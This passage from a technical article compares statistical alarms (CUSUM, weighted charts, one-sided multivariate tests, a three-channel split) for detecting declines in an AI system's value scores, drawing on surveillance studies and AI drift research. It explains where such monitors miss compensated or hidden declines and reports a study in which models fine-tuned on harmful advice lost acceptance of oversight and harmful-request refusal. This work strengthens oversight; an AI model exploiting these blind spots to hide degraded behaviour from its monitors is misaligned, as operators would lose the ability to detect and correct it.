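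The limit for that alert is two standard deviations below the raters' average score, and Netflix recalculates it every week. This avoids blaming the judge in a week when the explanations are hard to rate, but it also makes the limit another moving baseline. For example, if three raters agree with the majority on 95%, 90% and 85% of the explanations, the judge needs at least 80%. If the raters agree on 95%, 80% and 65%, the judge needs only 50%. Netflix's judges stayed within the limits throughout a five-week test, so the test couldn't show how well the system responds when a judge changes.

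## Alarms designed to detect decline

An operator who mainly worries about decline can use an alarm that ignores improvement. The simplest one monitors the average of the value scores, weighted if some values matter more, and fires only when that average falls. Since a real decline usually lasts, the alarm can also add up the falls across successive checks.

### Adding up falls in the average

The standard way to do this is a CUSUM. Let *L* be the baseline average and *L*ₜ the average at check *t*. The running sum *S* starts at zero and changes at each check:

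*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + (*L* − *L*ₜ) − *k*)

The alarm fires when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* stops small random falls from building up, and according to Fricker it is usually set to half the change to be detected. Because the sum can't go below zero, a long good period doesn't offset a later decline.

In the running example with correlations of 0.9, the average has a standard deviation of 0.48. To detect the equal decline of 0.8, the operator sets *k* to 0.4. A limit of 1.0 gives about 150 checks between false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 0.67% per check. Suppose the next three averages are 0.6, 1.1 and 0.7 below the baseline. The sum rises to 0.2, then 0.9, then 1.2, and the alarm fires at the third check. An alarm that tested each average separately at the same false-alarm rate would need a fall of 1.19, so it would have missed all three.

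The CUSUM takes about three checks on average to detect the equal decline, compared with nearly five for the single-check alarm. The advantage is larger for small declines. If every score falls by only 0.3, a CUSUM designed for that size (*k* = 0.15, *h* = 2.1) takes about 13 checks and the single-check alarm about 31. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) gives an example from escalator maintenance. Its CUSUM would have fired by the 16th observation even with a limit that allows one false alarm in about 3,000. A single-observation chart never fired, even with a limit that allows one in 50.

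An exponentially weighted chart tracks a smoothed average of the scores instead. With a weight of 0.1 on each new score, this average has a standard deviation of 0.11, so a limit three standard deviations below the baseline is 0.33 points down. Without noise, the equal decline crosses that limit at the sixth check. Because the operator compares the average with a fixed baseline, the chart also catches a slow slide of 0.02 points per output, which SAFi can miss. After 100 outputs of that slide, the smoothed average is down 1.82 points, against a true fall of 2.0.

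*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) uses one-sided charts of this kind on a model's errors. It recommends setting the limit by simulation when the data's distribution under normal conditions is uncertain, as it often is for ratings from 1 to 5. The method can also monitor the judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using a CUSUM chart to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge. An alarm would prompt a review of the system, the judge, the rubric and the mix of cases.

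A one-sided alarm works only if scores fall when the system gets worse. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a case where they didn't. As models lost accuracy over long conversations, their replies became more alike and stayed coherent, so scores for coherence and stability rose. No alarm limit would help in that case, because the operator is measuring the wrong things.

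### When gains hide a loss

The compensated fall leaves the average at exactly 3.8, so neither chart can detect it, however long it lasts. Two other summaries are supposed to let high scores offset low ones less than the average does. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five scores, which penalises an uneven profile. The minimum is the lowest score.

| Profile | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
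|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.80 | 3.79 | 3.40 |
| Equal decline | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.60 |
| Proportional decline | 3.04 | 3.03 | 2.72 |
| Single collapse | 3.44 | 3.37 | 2.21 |
| Equal improvement | 4.60 | 4.59 | 4.20 |
| Compensated fall | 3.80 | 3.71 | 2.40 |

The geometric mean hardly helps. It drops by 0.08 when honesty loses 1.6 points, a tenth of its drop in the equal decline. It falls sharply when a score is close to zero, but a scale that starts at 1 has no such scores. Renumbering the scale to run from 0 to 4 only increases the drop to 0.12.

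The minimum does register the compensated fall, but it depends only on the lowest score. Honesty could slip from 4.0 to 3.4 without changing it, because autonomy is already at 3.4.

Giving honesty more weight in the average doesn't solve the problem either, because it just changes which losses the average can hide. If honesty counts three times as much as each other value, the compensated fall lowers the weighted average by 0.46. But if care falls by 1.6 instead and the other four values each rise by 0.4, the same weighted average goes up by 0.11.

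### One-sided tests on several scores

Statisticians have faced a similar problem in clinical trials, where a treatment may improve several outcomes at once. Peter O'Brien's *Procedures for comparing samples with multiple endpoints* (1984) describes tests that are powerful when one treatment is better on every outcome. The simplest divides each outcome's change by its standard deviation and adds the results. Another, generalised least squares, gives less weight to outcomes that are strongly correlated with one another. For example, if two scores correlate at 0.943 and a third correlates with neither, the first two each get a weight of 0.51 and the third gets 1.

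O'Brien's third test ranks all the patients on each outcome, adds up each patient's ranks and compares the totals between treatments. In the simulations it had relatively good power and accurate false-alarm rates, and O'Brien recommended it for general use. It would suit value scores, which often cluster near the top of the scale. A sum can work well even when the changes differ in size. *Applications of the Wei-Lachin Multivariate One-Sided Test for Multiple Outcomes* makes this point about another test based on a simple sum, which it describes as more powerful than corrected separate tests or a test like Hotelling's when a treatment helps on every outcome.

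A sum still misses changes that cancel. In 1996 Dean Follmann proposed a compromise that adds a condition on direction to Hotelling's test. An alarm for declines goes off only if the squared Mahalanobis distance exceeds its limit and the changes add up to a negative number. When nothing has changed, half of all large distances come with a negative sum by chance. The operator can therefore use the 10% limit and keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, which lowers the limit for five scores from 11.07 to 9.24.

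With correlations of 0.9, Follmann's correction raises the power to detect the equal decline from 21% to about 31%, while an alarm on the average alone reaches 51%. The correction also makes the test miss some declines. The single collapse lowers the average by only 0.36, so random variation makes the measured average rise about 23% of the time. The corrected test then fails to fire, although the uncorrected test almost always would. For the compensated fall, the corrected test fails to fire half the time. McIntosh (2022) shows in *Calculating Sample Size for Follmann's Simple Multivariate Test for One-Sided Alternatives* that Follmann's guaranteed minimum power applies when the true changes sum in the expected direction.

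In 2006, Murat Testik and George Runger proposed another method. For each new profile, it considers only sets of true changes that all go in the direction of interest, and finds the one closest to the profile in Mahalanobis distance. A computer can solve this quadratic programming problem quickly. The test statistic is the squared Mahalanobis distance between that set of changes and no change at all.

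If the scores are independent, the method replaces every rise with zero. The compensated fall then counts as a fall of 1.6 in honesty, with a statistic of 10.2, and the equal improvement counts as no change. Because rises no longer contribute, the 5% limit for five scores drops to about 7.5. With positive correlations the limit is higher, approaching 10.4 as the correlation approaches 1.

Strong correlation can also make an alarm meant for declines fire because a score improved. Suppose honesty alone rises by 1.789 and every correlation is 0.9. The other scores would normally have risen too. Because they didn't, the method estimates that each one really fell by about 1.61 and that a shared upward fluctuation hid the losses. The resulting statistic is 90, which sets off the alarm.

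Fassò (1998), in *One-sided Multivariate Testing and Environmental Monitoring*, avoids this with a one-sided test, because only rises in pollution matter. A test that treats all directions alike would give many false alarms when the air got cleaner and would be less efficient at detecting rises. Fassò's statistic is the squared distance from the new observation to the nearest state in which no pollutant has increased. With the signs reversed to detect declines in value scores, the statistic is zero when only honesty improves and 12.8 in the single collapse.

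For two pollutants, Fassò compared this joint statistic with separate one-sided tests. When the pollutants were uncorrelated, the joint statistic's power was up to 15% higher if both rose. At a correlation of 0.75 the two approaches were about equally powerful, and at −0.75 the joint statistic was up to 2.5 times as powerful. Fassò concludes that neither is always better and that separate tests are good enough when the measurements are strongly positively correlated. *Multi-Parameter One-Sided Monitoring Tests*, on the quality of forestry products, also objects that likelihood-ratio tests of this kind have to limit false alarms in the least favourable case, which reduces their power in all the others.

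### A comparison for disease surveillance

The most useful practical comparison is *Directionally-Sensitive Multivariate Control Charts in Practice* (Yahav and Shmueli, 2012), which tests Follmann's method and Testik and Runger's method for detecting disease outbreaks. Outbreaks raise the number of patients with particular complaints. Yahav and Shmueli applied both methods to each day's data separately, as Hotelling's chart does, and to exponentially weighted averages of each series. They also tried restarting Follmann's weighted chart after every alarm.

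In simulations with 2 to 20 series and known correlations, all the charts gave false alarms on about 5% of days, as intended. When Yahav and Shmueli had to estimate the correlations, 100 days of data were enough for up to five series, but larger sets needed at least 300. They then added one-day spikes and gradual outbreaks to some or all of the series. Testik and Runger's method generally detected more spikes, especially when few series were affected, but this advantage disappeared when nearly all the series rose together, as in a uniform change. The weighted charts were better at detecting gradual outbreaks.

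Those charts were also more sensitive to correlation between one day's count and the next. At a correlation of 0.35, the false alarm rate on two series rose from 5% to between 18% and 20%. On ten series it reached 40% with Follmann's method and 65% with Testik and Runger's. A CUSUM on value scores has the same weakness if difficult requests arrive in runs, so an operator has to allow for this when setting the limit.

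Yahav and Shmueli also used nearly four years of data on emergency visits in a US city, divided into 13 series by type of complaint. After removing seasonal and weekly patterns, they added 32 spikes, each in a random subset of the series.

| Chart | False alarms without added spikes | Spikes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Follmann, single days | 16% | 80% |
| Testik and Runger, single days | 16% | 88% |
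| Follmann, weighted | 16% | 84% |
| Follmann, weighted with restart | 8% | 78% |
| Testik and Runger, weighted | 21% | 81% |

The difference between 80% and 88% is two or three spikes, and Yahav and Shmueli say they couldn't test whether such differences were significant. In the data with added spikes, Testik and Runger's single-day chart also had more false alarms than Follmann's (20% against 15%). Some false alarms may have been real outbreaks, since nobody had labelled the original data. Still, all the joint charts detected more spikes than 13 separate charts did at the same false-alarm rate.

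Another experiment added falls to one of two correlated series. Yahav and Shmueli were surprised that Testik and Runger's charts flagged these falls as outbreaks. The honesty example above suggests that this happens because when one series falls alone, the other looks too high. Follmann's single-day chart had the opposite problem and did poorly when one series rose as the other fell.

### Separating the level from the rest

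An operator can avoid forcing everything into one statistic by splitting the squared Mahalanobis distance into two parts. Let *d̄* be the average change and *dᵢ* the change in score *i*. If all *n* scores have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, then

*M*² = *n*d̄² / (σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)) + Σ(*dᵢ* − *d̄*)² / (σ²(1 − ρ))

The first part is *z*², where *z* is the change in the average, measured in standard deviations. The operator can record the sign of *z* before squaring it. The remainder measures how unevenly the scores changed. If the correlations are unequal, the split is still exact when O'Brien's generalised least squares sum replaces the average.

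At a correlation of 0.9, the five changes in the running example split as follows, with *z* positive for a fall.

| Change | Level, *z* | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Equal decline | 1.67 | 0 |
| Proportional decline | 1.58 | 0.6 |
| Single collapse | 0.75 | 102.4 |
| Equal improvement | −1.67 | 0 |
| Compensated fall | 0 | 128.0 |

A uniform decline and a uniform improvement of the same size have the same Mahalanobis distance, but their changes in level have opposite signs. When a fall in some scores is offset by rises in others, the level stays the same but the remainder is very large.

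This suggests an alarm with three channels, which check for a fall in the level, a large remainder, and any value below its floor. The operator divides the acceptable false-alarm rate among them. In this example, the level channel gets 3%, because broad declines are the hardest to detect, and the others get 1% each. The level channel fires when *z* exceeds 1.88, and the remainder channel fires when the remainder exceeds 13.3.

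A floor of 2.5 would give a false alarm on at least 3.6% of single profiles, so the operator lowers it to 2.15 to keep false alarms within the 1% limit.

The next table gives the power of this alarm and the four original methods, each with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The separate limits and the alarm on the average both fire only on decreases.

| Alarm | Equal decline | Proportional decline | Single collapse | Equal improvement | Compensated fall |
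|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 39% | 36% | 33% | 39% | 34% |
| Cosine similarity | 26% | 17% | almost 100% | 1% | almost 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 21% | 23% | almost 100% | 21% | almost 100% |
| Separate limits | 50% | 48% | 95% | under 1% | 89% |
| Average score | 51% | 48% | 18% | under 1% | 5% |
| Three channels | 42% | 40% | almost 100% | 1% | almost 100% |

The 17% for cosine similarity on proportional declines comes entirely from noise, so averaging more profiles barely changes it. Averaging does improve the level channel. With four profiles averaged, the three-channel alarm detects the equal decline about 93% of the time, and the operator can return the floors to 2.5.

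Separate limits again do well when the scores are strongly correlated, as Fassò's advice suggests. They detect slightly more uniform declines than the three channels and miss only a few of the collapses. If the scores are independent, the level channel gives the three-channel alarm a clear advantage on the equal decline, which it detects 96% of the time, compared with 74% for separate limits. But the three-channel alarm detects the single collapse only about 70% of the time, compared with 90% for separate limits. An operator who doesn't know how the scores correlate has a better reason to use three channels than one who knows the scores nearly coincide.

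### What the extra channels cost

An alarm on the average alone has 51% power to detect the equal decline. Sharing the 5% among three channels lowers that power to 42%, and equal shares would lower it to about a third. The loss grows if the operator also monitors topics separately. *Who Drifted* runs 30 alarms, one for each combination of five values and six topics, with a total false-alarm rate of 10%. Each alarm fires only when its measure of evidence reaches 300, while a single alarm would need only 10.

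Fewer alarms can be worse, however. When *Who Drifted* pooled all topics for each value, the monitor never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, even with 30% of outputs sent to the stronger judge. The right number of alarms depends on the operator's judgment of how likely and how bad each kind of decline would be.

The remainder also has no sign. If honesty alone rose by 1.789, the remainder would be 102.4, the same as in the collapse. A large remainder is therefore a reason to look at the individual changes, but it doesn't justify restoring the previous version automatically. The floors add very little to the power figures above, because another channel usually fires first. They matter more when the baseline is wrong, since they don't depend on it.

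Combining several drift measures into an index is tempting because it produces one number again. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, do this for a language model that repeatedly revises its own answers. Their Goal Drift Index is a weighted sum of four comparisons with the original answer:

- semantic drift, half the cosine distance between text embeddings (weight 0.38);
- distributional drift, how far the embeddings of recent answers have moved as a group (0.29);
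- structural drift, absolute changes in features such as length and number of lines (0.21);
- lexical drift, the difference between word frequencies (0.12).

They learned the weights from examples that people had labelled as drifting or not, and a run stops when the index exceeds 0.44.

All four parts are zero or positive, so their sum can't show whether the answers improved. On programming tasks, average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 while the index averaged 0.32. A larger improvement could have pushed the index over the limit and stopped the run. Sahoo and colleagues also measure quality and violations of explicit rules separately, and those measures show whether the answers got better or worse.

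The same holds for an index made from Euclidean, cosine and Mahalanobis distance, whatever the weights. The index needs at least one signed part.

### Testing an alarm with known changes

An operator can check an alarm by adding known changes to recorded scores, much as Yahav and Shmueli added spikes to hospital data:

1. Take profiles from a stable period. Use some to set the baseline and limits, and keep the rest for the test.
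2. Run the alarm on the untouched test profiles to measure its false-alarm rate.
3. Choose a starting point and apply one of the five changes to every later profile.
4. Record whether the alarm fires and after how many checks.
5. Repeat this with other starting points and sizes, then compare alarms that have the same false-alarm rate.

The altered scores have to be ones the judge could give. If individual ratings are whole numbers, subtracting 0.8 from each produces impossible scores. The operator can instead lower a random 80% of the ratings by one point, leaving any 1s unchanged and lowering other ratings to make up the difference. Resampling whole profiles, or whole days, preserves the correlations that determine how Mahalanobis distance behaves. Every test should also include an improvement of the same size, to check whether the alarm responds to the direction of the change.

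The closest published test appears to be in *Who Drifted*. It used 1,498 items from HelpSteer2, scored on five values, and built streams of 1,200 items with a change after the first 300. To imitate a worse system, it replaced later items in one category with items that the stronger judge had scored low and the cheaper judge had scored high. When the target was helpfulness on creative tasks, the monitor detected the decline in 41 of 60 runs. Across other combinations of value and topic, its power ranged from 0 to 100%.

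That experiment tests a local collapse. *Who Drifted* also simulated a harsher judge by lowering scores by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which resembles a uniform decline if the reduction applies to every value. With too few anchors, the system alarm usually fired first, so separate one-sided alarms can evidently detect a large, broad decline. But the study does not compare these alarms with Euclidean, cosine or Mahalanobis distance. No published study seems to have injected a uniform decline into value scores and compared all four methods at the same false-alarm rate.

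Changing recorded scores also tests only the formula. Testing the judge as well requires making the system worse on purpose. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, with the share of harmful answers ranging from none to all. Kaplan first compared each model with itself by asking every question twice. On questions about self-interest, such as whether the model declines resources it doesn't need, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, about the number expected by chance.

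Kaplan also calculated the smallest change that each comparison would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors for a two-sided test at the 5% level. This was about 3 percentage points for the more consistent model and up to 11 for the other. Reporting this figure makes a result of "no change" much more informative, because readers can see how large a change could have gone unnoticed. In the running example, the smallest fall that a one-sided alarm on the average would detect 80% of the time is 1.19 points for one profile and 0.30 for an average of 16 profiles.

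Training entirely on harmful advice produced a broad but uneven decline. Compared with training on correct advice, it lowered the share of acceptable answers by 12.1 percentage points on self-interest, 2.7 on accepting human oversight (within the noise) and 16.3 on refusing harmful requests. An equal decline on all three measures accounts for about 77% of the squared length of that change. In an earlier trial run with seven dimensions, the overall score didn't move while two dimensions clearly did, so an alarm on the average alone would have missed the change.

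Those figures are for a model that reasoned before answering. When three-quarters of its training was harmful, its self-interest score fell by only 1.2 points, too little to detect. When Kaplan switched its reasoning off, the score fell by 30.4 points. An alarm that had passed every test on recorded scores would still have missed this decline if the operator had collected scores only with reasoning on.
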